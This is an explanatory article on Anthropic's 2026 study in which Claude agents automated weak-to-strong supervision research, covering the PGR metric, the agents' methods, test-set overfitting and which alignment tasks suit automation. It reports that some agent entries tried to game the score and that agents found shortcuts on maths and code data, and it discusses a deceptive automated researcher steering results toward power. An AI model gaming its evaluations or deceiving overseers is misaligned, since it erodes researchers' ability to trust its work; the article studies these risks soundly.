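# What Anthropic's April 2026 automated alignment researcher results imply for handing alignment work to AI

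## What two questions did Anthropic set out to answer?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6, working on their own for five days, had closed 97% of a performance gap on an open problem in AI alignment. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in seven days. Anthropic said it had deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much messier.

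Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Claude is a large language model. It first learns from a huge amount of text, and its developers then shape its behaviour with further training. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone also has to notice where it fails and invent something better, and few researchers do this work.

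### Keeping up, and overseeing something smarter

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the post that announced the result, opens with two questions. One is whether the most capable AI models, which already help to build their successors, could also speed up alignment research and so help to align themselves.

There was already evidence for this premise. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the study, had written three months earlier in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude now produced almost all research code, which people had mostly written by hand at the start of 2025. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI speeds up the development of more capable models more than it speeds up alignment research, each new model will have less alignment work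 behind it than the last.

Writing code is only part of alignment research, though. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike distinguished two kinds of work. The first is ordinary machine-learning engineering: implementing experiments, running them, and looking at the results. Leike expected the field as a whole to automate that part anyway. The second is specific to alignment, such as working out which experiments would improve human oversight of AI, or what to do next after finishing a paper. Experts disagree a good deal about these questions. Leike argued that speeding up alignment relative to everything else would require automating this second kind of work too.

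In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the 2026 study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue for automation because there are far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. They say that work on well-specified problems takes researchers' time away from the vaguer and riskier ideas that most need human judgement, and that automating it would free them to pursue those ideas.

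Anthropic's other question is what to do once models are smarter than people. It gives the example of code, much of which models already write. If they start writing millions of lines too complicated for anyone to parse, it could become very hard to tell whether they are doing what their developers intended. A supervisor would want to know whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, and whether the model answers questions about it honestly. A person who cannot follow the code cannot check any of these, and so cannot give the ratings that training from human feedback depends on. In January 2026 Leike described current alignment work as "easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce, and called alignment without that advantage an unsolved problem.

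Research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided is called scalable oversight. Anthropic's post uses the term for all work on aligning models smarter than humans. Leike's 2023 definition was narrower, covering techniques in which AI helps people evaluate difficult work. For example, people are bad at finding bugs in code, but if a second model critiques the code by pointing to a line and explaining what is wrong with it, a person can often confirm the bug quickly. Such techniques depend on the hope that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.

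### Weak-to-strong supervision and its score

The second question is hard to study by experiment. If a task is beyond human judgement, nobody has the right answers, so nobody can measure whether a way of supervising the model has worked.

Weak-to-strong supervision gets around this by using a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor and a larger, stronger model in place of the AI that is smarter than its supervisor. The weak model (the teacher) labels a set of examples, making many mistakes. The experimenter trains the strong model (the student) using only those labels, then tests it against known correct answers that were not used in training.

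A student model can do better than its teacher if it learns the intended task without copying the teacher's mistakes. This is possible because the student may already have learned a great deal about the task from its initial training on text, in which case the teacher's labels only have to show which parts of that knowledge the task requires. The student may also learn the mistakes, however, and end up no better than the teacher.

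The measure of how much better is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. Suppose, with invented accuracies, that the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. The gap is 20 percentage points. A student that gets 64.6% right has recovered 4.6 of those points, so its PGR is 4.6/20, or 0.23. A student that gets 79.4% right has recovered 19.4 points, so its PGR is 0.97. These two PGRs are the actual results from the 2026 study, 0.23 for the human researchers and 0.97 for the Claude agents.

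A PGR of 0.97 means that the student came very close to the result that correct labels would have given, not that it was 97% accurate. The better student in this example still gets about one question in five wrong. The score also depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the ceiling had been 62%, an improvement of less than two percentage points would have produced the same 0.97, and ordinary noise in the test could have changed the score a lot. This is one reason to choose a teacher and a student that are far apart in ability, as Wen and colleagues did. A student that ends up worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

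In its post, Anthropic describes a score of 1 as the best performance the strong model could possibly deliver. Wen and colleagues define it more precisely as matching the strong model trained on correct labels. Because that is the result of one training method, a better method could in principle score above 1.

More important, experimenters can calculate PGR only on tasks whose answers are already known, because they need correct labels both to set the ceiling and to score the student. People won't have those answers when they supervise an AI on work they cannot judge. Researchers therefore use PGR to compare methods in advance on stand-in tasks, hoping that the good ones will still work when nobody knows the answers.

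### Why one experiment bears on both

In the 2026 study, Claude agents proposed alignment experiments, ran them and analysed the results without step-by-step human direction. Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers, or AARs. They worked on weak-to-strong supervision and were scored by PGR. Whether they could raise PGR helps answer the first question, since raising it is a piece of alignment research. The methods they found help answer the second, since a weaker supervisor might use them to train a stronger model.

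If the agents raise the score honestly, that is direct evidence that they can do this piece of research. It is also evidence about overseeing AI smarter than people, but only if the methods work on tasks and models other than the ones the agents developed them on, and if a small language model is a reasonable stand-in for a human.

Anthropic also chose this problem because progress on it could help train AI to do alignment research. Much of that research can't be scored automatically, and human judgements of it are a weak training signal, so it is hard to train an AI to do it well. A weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains might make training on those judgements more effective. The post gives the example of training Claude to scope research projects. The improved automated researchers could then do further work on the oversight problem.

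### The 2023 plan

The idea for this loop predates the study. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team gave itself four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. To do this, it planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run a very large number of copies.

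Leike told Filan that AI would take over alignment research one type of task at a time, rather than one employee's job at a time, and people would concentrate on whatever was left. The gains are largest when AI does nearly all the tasks. At 99%, the same people can in effect produce a hundred times as much research, and at 99.9%, a thousand times as much. Leike also thought that AI progress might become very fast, and that human researchers alone would then have no chance of keeping pace with it, the same concern Anthropic raised in its first question three years later.

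The second question, whether an automated researcher could be trusted, was already a condition of the same plan. Such a researcher would produce far more work than people could inspect, and a deceptive one could present its results so that acting on them gave it, or a related system, more power. Leike said the team needed a useful researcher that it trusted enough to hand the work to, rather than the most capable one it could build.

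Weak-to-strong supervision was one proposal for earning that trust. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), published in December 2023 by a group at OpenAI that included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, introduced both the experimental set-up and the PGR score. The group used labels from small models to train larger ones, up to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on a set of standard language tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised the figure to nearly 80%.

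The plain method did much worse on the task closest to real alignment training, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Developers use models trained on this task, known as reward models, to supply the ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2026, Wen and colleagues chose the same kind of task for the Claude agents but used different models and data, so the percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

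Burns and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the analogy. The student in their experiments may have seen good human answers to similar questions during its initial training, whereas a superhuman model will not have read superhuman answers. A model trained on human writing will also probably be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the supervisor's mistakes, while the large models in the experiments were rather bad at copying small ones. They tested an extreme version of the second problem by adding the teacher's answer to every question, so that copying it was trivial. Average PGR under the plain method fell from about 0.2 to almost nothing. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 on the original tasks to about 0.05.

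Under the plan in an appendix to the 2023 paper, developers would use the method, along with other techniques, to align the first model capable of automating alignment research. They would check that model with the best tests available, then have it work on aligning its far smarter successors. The 2026 study partly reverses this order by having automated researchers work on the supervision method that was meant to make such researchers trustworthy.

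Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Lazzaro reported in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (2024) that Leike joined Anthropic within the month and named three subjects for a new team: scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. The April 2026 study combines all three. Kirchner had also joined Anthropic, and he and Leike wrote the study with Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu and Joe Benton.

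The study came partly out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which Anthropic pays outside researchers a stipend, covers their computing costs and gives them mentors from its staff. Leike is one of the possible mentors. Like other fellows' projects, the study used models that anyone can download. The "strong" student was a small model with about four billion parameters. It was strong only in comparison with its teacher, which was an eighth of its size, and it was far less capable than the Claude agents experimenting on it.

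## What did the Claude agents achieve, and did it hold elsewhere?

The agents had to find better ways to train one small language model on another's labels. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both from the Chinese company Alibaba. "Base" means the student had only had its initial training on text. Wen and colleagues picked this pair because the gap between the two models was wide, the teacher still did better than chance, and a training run took less than two hours, which let an agent try an idea and get its score within a few hours.

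The student had to learn to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The training examples came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections of chat replies with human ratings. The teacher learned from one part of the examples, with the correct labels, and then labelled another part for the student to train on.

The test also had two parts. The in-distribution questions came from the same two collections as the training examples. The out-of-distribution questions came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, benchmarks other researchers had built to test reward models. A student that had learned only the quirks of HelpSteer should do badly on these.

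Each of the nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and saved their code to a shared store, so they could build on each other's work. They could submit predictions any number of times to a remote server, which held the correct labels and returned a PGR score. They also had ready-made functions for training and running models, and working code for the methods the human researchers had already tried.

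Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Anthropic's two examples are using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and considering whether to give some training examples more weight than others. The agents then chose their own ideas, ran their own experiments and decided what to try next.

The Claude agents worked for a total of 800 hours over five days, or about 89 hours each. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including Claude usage and the training runs. The agents raised the best PGR on the chat test from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97.

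### How one of the methods works

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. One of them, EM Posterior, scored 0.78 and is the method Anthropic later tried on one of its own models.

Before the student trains on any of the teacher's labels, the method measures which replies it already prefers. A program prompts the student to choose the better of two replies and records the probabilities the student assigns to the answers "A" and "B". Because the wording of the question and the order of the replies can affect a language model's answer, the program repeats this with, for example, three wordings and both orders. The average of the six readings is taken as the student's preference, and their spread indicates how far to trust it.

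The method next estimates when the teacher makes mistakes. It doesn't have the correct answers, so it uses the student's leanings as a second, partly independent source of information. It assumes that the teacher's error rate on an example depends on how confident the teacher was, which way the student leans and how steadily, and whether the two agree, all of which can be observed. It then looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most probable.

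The third step combines the two sources using Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student's leaning gives reply A a 70% chance of being the better one, and the teacher has chosen B. Suppose also that on examples like this the teacher is barely better than a coin toss: it chooses B 60% of the time when B is right, and 40% of the time when A is right. The chance that A is better is then

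$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

The method replaces the teacher's label with A, though with low confidence. If the teacher were right 90% of the time on such examples, the same calculation would give A only a 21% chance, and the method would keep the teacher's label.

Finally, the student trains on these revised labels, which are probabilities rather than definite answers. The trained student's predictions should be more accurate than the untrained student's, so the method uses them to re-estimate the teacher's errors, revises the labels again, and retrains the student. It does this twice. The "EM" in the name stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden values (here the correct labels) and refitting the model that depends on them.

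These techniques were already familiar. In 2023, Burns and colleagues listed noise modelling among the common ways of learning from unreliable labels. The agent put together a version that worked well on this problem.

### Two other methods

CCS + Evolution Strategy scored highest of the five, at 0.93. It searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that seems to separate better replies from worse ones, again without using any correct labels. It then trains the student mostly on examples where that pattern agrees with the teacher. Next, it makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves them in whatever direction makes the student's answers more confident and more consistent. An answer is consistent if the student picks the same reply whichever one comes first. The method repeats this whole process to produce sixteen students and averages their predictions, leaving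 out the most extreme ones.

The averaging makes the 0.93 a little harder to interpret. Averaging many models tends to raise accuracy whatever labels they learned from, so it could also raise the ceiling. Burns and colleagues had a similar problem when an extra stage of training helped every model, so they gave the ceiling model the same stage before calculating PGR. Unless the ceiling here also comes from averaged models, some of the 0.93 comes from averaging rather than from better use of the teacher.

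Overlap Density scored 0.75. It trains the student on only the half of the examples whose teacher labels best fit how the student already represents the text. For instance, an example ranks higher if the teacher gave the same label to other examples that the student represents similarly.

Wen and colleagues call most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple, but offer this one as an example of an "alien" idea. That seems too strong, because Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) had introduced overlap density more than a year earlier in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. In their account, some examples contain both an easy pattern, which a weak model can use, and a hard pattern, which only a strong model can learn. The weak model labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern, and the strong model can then learn the hard pattern from them. Shin and colleagues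 proposed collecting data with as many such examples as possible. The agent's recipe for scoring examples is different, but the name and the idea of selecting the data from which a strong student can learn most had both appeared in the 2024 paper.

Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. The complexity of the methods, measured by code length and Claude's own ratings, rose with PGR at first and then levelled off while PGR kept rising, so the agents were not simply adding more techniques.

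### What helped the agents

Wen and colleagues also ran a second team of nine agents without the different starting suggestions. These agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly than the first team and finished with a lower score, but Anthropic says they still reached almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.69. So most of the improvement over the human baseline probably didn't depend on the suggestions.

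The comparison involved only one team of each kind, so luck could account for some of the difference. Later evidence is also less favourable to the idea that variety helps. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic's August follow-up on different problems, found no correlation between the diversity of the agents' ideas and their performance, and no benefit from giving five agents different human-written ideas to start from. Those starting ideas were specific proposals, whereas the April suggestions were only broad directions, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other. But together they don't establish that agents should, as a rule, start in different places.

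During development, the researchers found that agents did better with no set workflow than with a fixed one that made them propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick check, train in full and analyse the results, in that order. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, agents without a set workflow first tested the assumption with a small experiment, and ran full training only if it held up. The fixed workflow moved agents on to full training without this test.

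The agents also did badly when Claude drew up a long list of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and an agent committed to one kept working on it after the early results were poor. The researchers had a similar objection to evolutionary search, a common automated approach that keeps and modifies the highest-scoring ideas. Such a search uses only the score, so it may drop a whole idea when a training run fails because of a badly chosen setting, while an agent can read the training logs, fix the setting and run it again.

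Wen and colleagues present these lessons about workflow as patterns from many development runs and say they did not validate them at full scale.

### The comparison with people

The human score of 0.23 was the best that two of the study's authors managed in seven days of tuning four methods from earlier papers. These were:

- training the student on all of the teacher's labels;
- training it only on labels the teacher gave with high confidence;
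- starting from the student's own untrained answers and ignoring the teacher;
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

A score of 0.23 looks reasonable for those methods. On chat preferences, the plain method of Burns and colleagues almost never got above 0.2. Their best result on that task was about 0.3 to 0.4, which required using the correct test labels to decide when to stop training. They described this as cheating. This comparison is only a rough check, but it doesn't suggest that the two authors in 2026 did a poor job.

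The score of 0.23 is much weaker evidence of what human researchers can do on the problem. The two authors were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also started with the humans' code and results, and Anthropic's graph of their progress begins at the human score. Two people working ten hours a day for a week would put in 140 hours, compared with the agents' 800, and the agents could submit a new set of predictions for scoring at any time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison", which seems about right.

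MDL Curriculum, one of the agents' simpler methods, suggests that the two human researchers had left many easy ideas untried. They had tried training only on the teacher's confident labels. MDL Curriculum starts the same way, with two passes over the half of the examples on which the teacher is most confident, but then makes three passes over all the examples. It halves the learning rate for these later passes so that the noisier labels don't undo what the student has already learned. The method scored 0.68. Any machine-learning researcher could have thought of it, and the two researchers might well have done so with a few more weeks.

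The study shows that for $18,000 and very little human time, a lab can search the space of possible methods far more thoroughly than two people did in a week. It doesn't show that Claude is a better alignment researcher than those two people. Anthropic similarly suggests that the sheer volume of ideas may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work.

### Is 0.97 too high?

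Researchers normally keep two sets of data separate from the training examples. They use a validation set as often as they like to choose between methods, and a test set once, at the end, to measure how good the chosen method is. If they choose the method by its test score, that score is no longer a fair estimate. Some methods score well partly because they happen to suit those particular questions, and choosing the highest scorer favours those methods.

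The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set". The 0.97 score is the highest of a very large number of attempts, so it is probably too high. Chen and colleagues chose their own best score from roughly 150 scored methods and likewise call it "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations".

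It is hard to say how much too high the result is, but the 2023 study provides a rough guide. When Burns and colleagues used the correct test labels only to decide when to stop training, PGR rose by about 5 percentage points on chat preferences and about 15 on the standard language tasks. The agents made far more decisions while they could see the test score. In an extreme case, they repeatedly trained with many random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers that make one run differ from the next) and built on whichever did best.

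But this kind of luck could hardly explain most of the improvement. In the invented example from the previous section, the gap between the teacher and the ceiling was 20 points of accuracy, so each point equals 0.05 of PGR. Picking the luckiest of many similar methods might add a point or two, or up to 0.1 of PGR, but raising PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 would take almost 15 points.

The out-of-distribution questions are a weaker safeguard than they might seem, because they counted towards the score the agents were trying to raise and so were no more hidden than the rest. Wen and colleagues also found, on their maths and coding data, that methods exploiting accidental patterns in a dataset could still do well on the out-of-distribution questions. Some of the agents' entries were attempts to game the score, and Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these. But part of a method's score can come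 from the particular questions on the test, even if the method doesn't game the score. The best check is to try the method on something the agents could not have tuned it for.

### Maths and code

Wen and colleagues had set aside two other datasets to test whether the results held elsewhere. The student had to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct in one, and whether programs were correct in the other. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to both datasets. They allowed new numerical settings for each dataset, but no part of a method could be added or removed.

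| Method, as found on chat data | PGR on maths | PGR on code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The agents' second-best method | 0.75 | below 0 |

The agents' best method scored 0.94 at checking maths, almost as high as its score on chat. This is the strongest evidence that its success wasn't specific to the chat test. Its score on code was half as high, but still about twice that of the best human-tuned method.

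The second-best method made the student worse than its teacher on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the method relies heavily on the student's answers from before training, which are much poorer on code than on maths. If those answers are often wrong, using them to overrule the teacher will turn correct labels into wrong ones. The method may well be EM Posterior, which fits this description and has the second-highest score of the five methods they set out.

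The test was limited because, although maths and code were new subjects, the teacher and student were the same two models and the task was still to choose between two possible answers. In 2023, Burns and colleagues held back their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks while they developed their methods. Holding back a model guards against a method that suits only one pair of models. The agents' methods had no such test until Anthropic tried one of them on Claude.

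### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model far larger than the student in the experiment, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The task was again to predict which chat replies people find more helpful. Their best version improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's two accounts of the trial differ on which method it tested. The announcement calls it the agents' "most effective method". The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) likewise reported that the "best method" had failed, and its headline said that the results "vanished in production". But in the technical report, Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and identify it as EM Posterior, which scored 0.78. The technical report is probably the more reliable account,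 because it is more specific and comes from the people who did the work. If so, the trial did not directly test the method that did best on chat and carried over to maths.

Wen and colleagues think the trouble was that Sonnet 4, the student, had preferences between the two replies that were too weak to correct the teacher's labels on Anthropic's production data. In the earlier example, suppose the student gives reply A a 50% chance instead of 70%, and the teacher, which is right 60% of the time, chooses B. Bayes' rule now gives B a 60% chance, so the teacher's choice stands. The same happens whenever the student has no preference and the teacher is better than chance. The method can then make a label less certain but never reverse it, so the student learns from much the same labels as before.

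The researchers suspect this happened because they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew, not because the method has a basic flaw. They had only asked the model to answer "A" or "B" immediately and measured the probability of each. Letting it reason first, or comparing how probable it found the text of each reply, might have produced a stronger leaning. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and testing it would require rerunning the trial with a better way of reading the model's preferences.

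One failed trial of one method can't show that the agents' discoveries are useless on large models. It can't even show that EM Posterior is useless on them, because the result would have been the same whether the method was flawed or just poorly applied. An effect "within the noise" also isn't necessarily zero. The result is measured in points on an evaluation, while the 0.78 is a share of a performance gap, so the two aren't directly comparable. If there was little room for improvement, even a good method could have added only a little.

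The trial shows that a high PGR on two small models does not guarantee an improvement on a large one, even on a similar task. Anthropic therefore has not shown that any of the April methods improved a model people actually use. It concludes from the trial that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given. EM Posterior, for example, needs a student with clear and mostly correct preferences before training. Qwen3-4B-Base had such preferences about chat replies, but Sonnet 4 did not, at least when questioned the way the researchers did it.

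Wen and colleagues suggest having agents work on several datasets at once, so that a trick that works on only one of them gains less. They also point out that experimenting on small models may lead the agents to the wrong ideas. Approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on showing the student worked examples in its prompt, mostly failed in the experiment because the student wasn't capable enough, and might do well on a larger model. An agent that experiments only on small models would learn to avoid these approaches. The alternative is to let the agents experiment on the large model itself, which Chen and colleagues did in August with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

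## Why did this task suit automation when most alignment research does not?

Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with "a single, objective measure of success" for the agents to optimise. In its April announcement, it wrote that most alignment problems "aren't nearly as neat", and that closing the gap between two small models did not mean the best current models had become "general-purpose alignment scientists".

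Wen and colleagues sound more confident in the technical report. They conclude that automated research is "already practical" on outcome-gradable problems, meaning problems where a program can score the result reliably. This is compatible with the announcement's warning about most of the field, because they also say that most of today's alignment research is not outcome-gradable.

Even for the remainder, the claim is broad and rests on a single problem. Wen and colleagues let the agents optimise PGR only on the chat data. On the maths and code data, the agents found various ways to get right answers without using either the teacher's labels or the student's own knowledge, so a high score there didn't show that they had found a better weak-to-strong method. This happened even though the researchers had worked to close such loopholes, for instance by making correct and incorrect programs equally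 common at every level of difficulty. So the score has to be hard to raise in any way but the intended one, as well as being something a program can calculate.

Wen and colleagues add that even when the main task has a clear score, a method used in a company's own systems must also meet vaguer requirements, such as running efficiently on the company's hardware and fitting its existing software.

### What made the problem easy to automate

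Anthropic's caveat mentions only the measure of success, but other features of the problem helped too.

The most basic reason this task suited automation is that people had rated the chat replies before the study began, so the correct answers already existed. People can reasonably disagree about which of two replies is better, but once the ratings exist, whether a student model predicts them is a factual question. The agents therefore had a precise problem to work on.

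A server could then score the agents' work without anyone reading it, and it returned a single number, so an agent could compare any two ideas. Reducing results to one number can take some thought. In the August follow-up, Chen and colleagues had three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour and combined them with a geometric mean (multiply the scores together, then take the root). Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%, and it would be zero if the third benchmark hadn't improved at all. They wanted to reward methods that improve every score. That seems sensible, but somebody had to choose the formula, and a different one would have led the agents to pursue different methods.

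Each training run also took under two hours, so the team's 800 hours allowed about 400 full-length runs if each agent ran one at a time and did nothing else. If a run had taken a week, none would have finished in the five days.

Failed experiments were also cheap and harmless. At $22 an hour, a wasted two-hour run cost about $44, and a small model that misjudges chat replies harms nobody, so the agents could try many ideas that didn't work. If every attempt tied up a large computing cluster for a month, someone would have to choose ideas carefully before testing them.

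The work was fast and cheap because it used small models, so the problem also had to be one that small models could represent. This advantage is the least secure, as the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 showed. Some problems may not appear in small models or short experiments. Chen and colleagues expect that harder alignment failures may show up only after an agent has worked for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs.

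According to *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026), how quickly AI can take over a research task also depends on how much training data exists for that type of work and how many fields the work draws on. Both factors made the April problem easier to automate, because much has been published on learning from unreliable labels and the agents needed little knowledge outside machine learning.

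### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Anthropic calls a task like raising PGR "crisp". Jan Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in a 2024 essay, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds an argument on that distinction. It defines a crisp task as one with clear criteria for success, where experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Examples are proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether somebody has done them well. Most tasks lie between these extremes.

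A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Nobody can specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise one reliably, so developers can train a model on their answers. On some other fuzzy tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", human judgement is systematically flawed. A model trained on those judgements learns to produce work that people think is right even when it is wrong.

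Tasks that look crisp often contain fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. A person or model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic situation, how to interpret an ambiguous reply and how to present the results. These small decisions affect whether the experiment is any good.

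*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts alignment research by how hard it is to evaluate, in a way that leaves more room for optimism. "Number-go-up" tasks are the easiest to evaluate, and raising PGR is clearly one of them. Conceptual research is the hardest. As in philosophy and futurism, people can't run an experiment and have to rely on thinking about the question, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. But Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles normal experimental science, which is harder to evaluate than a rising number but which people have generally evaluated well.

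If that is right, people can sometimes tell good work from bad even when a task has no automatic score. So AI may still be able to do most alignment research, even though most of it isn't outcome-gradable. But for research that isn't, a lab can't simply leave nine agents with a scoring server for five days and expect a useful result.

### Why alignment has more of the fuzzy kind

Capabilities research, the work of making models better at tasks, also has fuzzy questions, such as whether an idea for a new training method is good, which is hard to tell in advance. But *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) points out that such questions usually get answered, because a good idea eventually raises benchmark scores. The developer trains a model, tests it, changes something and tries again.

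The equivalent test for alignment would be to deploy a model and see whether it does harm. Griffin, in a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to learn whether it works, but patients may die if it doesn't, whereas testing it in a dish is safe but the result may not hold in people.

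Capabilities research has fairly good options along this range. Griffin's example is training an AI to make money. A company could start with a virtual trading account, move to a real one, and finally have the AI try to raise the value of a whole business by any legal means. Each step gives more direct evidence and risks more money, but even at the last step an irresponsible company could survive a few failures and learn from them. By contrast, a developer cannot release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training.

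Alignment researchers therefore use proxies, which they can measure safely, in place of the thing they care about. Bowkis and colleagues mention behavioural tests, signals from inside the model, red teaming, and experiments on weaker, safer models. A program can score many of these, but someone then has to judge what the scores imply about a deployed model with real opportunities to do damage, and that judgement is fuzzy even when the scores are precise.

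This argument is weaker for models that can't yet do catastrophic harm. Developers deploy those models, hear about misbehaviour from users, and correct it in the next version. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike counts users' impressions as part of the evidence that Anthropic's models became better aligned during 2025. The difficulty grows as models become more capable, because a single failure could be too serious to learn from, and success with weaker models may not carry over.

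### Five tasks compared

The table checks five pieces of alignment research for the features that helped in April. Sycophancy here means giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

| Task | Are there known answers? | Can a program score it? | Time per attempt | Can small models stand in? | Cost of a failed idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raising PGR | Yes | Yes | Under two hours | Uncertain | About $44 |
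| Reducing sycophancy on benchmarks | Yes, as each benchmark defines them | Yes | About 30 minutes of training | Yes, for models up to a few times larger | Low |
| Finding what a model knows but does not say | Only where people already know the truth | Only there | Hours, on small test cases | Uncertain | Low in tests, high if people trust a wrong answer |
| Deciding whether an honesty test measures honesty | No | No | No clear end point | Doubtful | High, since later work relies on the test |
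| Choosing a research agenda | No | No | Months or years | No | Months of researchers' time |

Reducing sycophancy suits automation almost as well as raising PGR, but only because people had already chosen the benchmarks. Before including a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand. They also excluded benchmarks on which the model already scored above 0.9, which left too little room to improve, or below 0.05, which might mean the model lacked the required ability. The choice of benchmarks had a large effect, since the methods agents found by optimising a single benchmark did not generalise.

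The study exists in two versions, which describe these benchmarks differently. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The other version, whose title claims only "well-characterized" failures, refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The second wording is better because, although a benchmark applies the same rule to every method, fallible people decided that the rule was a good measure of sycophancy.

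Finding what a model knows but does not say is harder to classify. A model may have learned that a claim is false and still repeat it, perhaps because its training rewarded answers that people expected. Chen and colleagues give drawing out such knowledge and scalable oversight as examples of hard-to-supervise research. But Leike lists scalable oversight among the areas where researchers have made progress measurable with PGR, along with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out a model's knowledge without giving it correct labels.

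Both descriptions make sense because they apply to different things. Leike means progress on stand-in tasks with known answers. The methods are eventually meant for problems where nobody knows the answers, and researchers then have to judge whether the stand-in tasks were similar enough to those problems.

For honesty tests, even the proxy measure may be unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues consider training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing new ones. Its predictions are easy to score, since a program can run the test and compare. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, an AI could learn to predict their results perfectly without learning much about honesty. To check whether a test works, researchers would need an independent way to tell when a model is being honest, and if they had one, they would have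 little need for the test.

Feedback on the choice of a research agenda is even slower. An agenda takes months or years to produce results, and researchers rarely learn what a different one would have found in the same time. Bowkis and colleagues classify choosing an agenda as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, and they include in it judging whether a whole body of research covers enough ground.

### Turning fuzzy tasks into crisp ones

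"How can people supervise an AI smarter than they are?" is a very vague research question. The OpenAI group made it precise in 2023 with the PGR score and a weak-to-strong supervision experiment, in which a weak model stands in for people and a stronger model stands in for the smarter AI. The Claude agents started from that setup, so they didn't have to think of the analogy or decide whether it was a good one.

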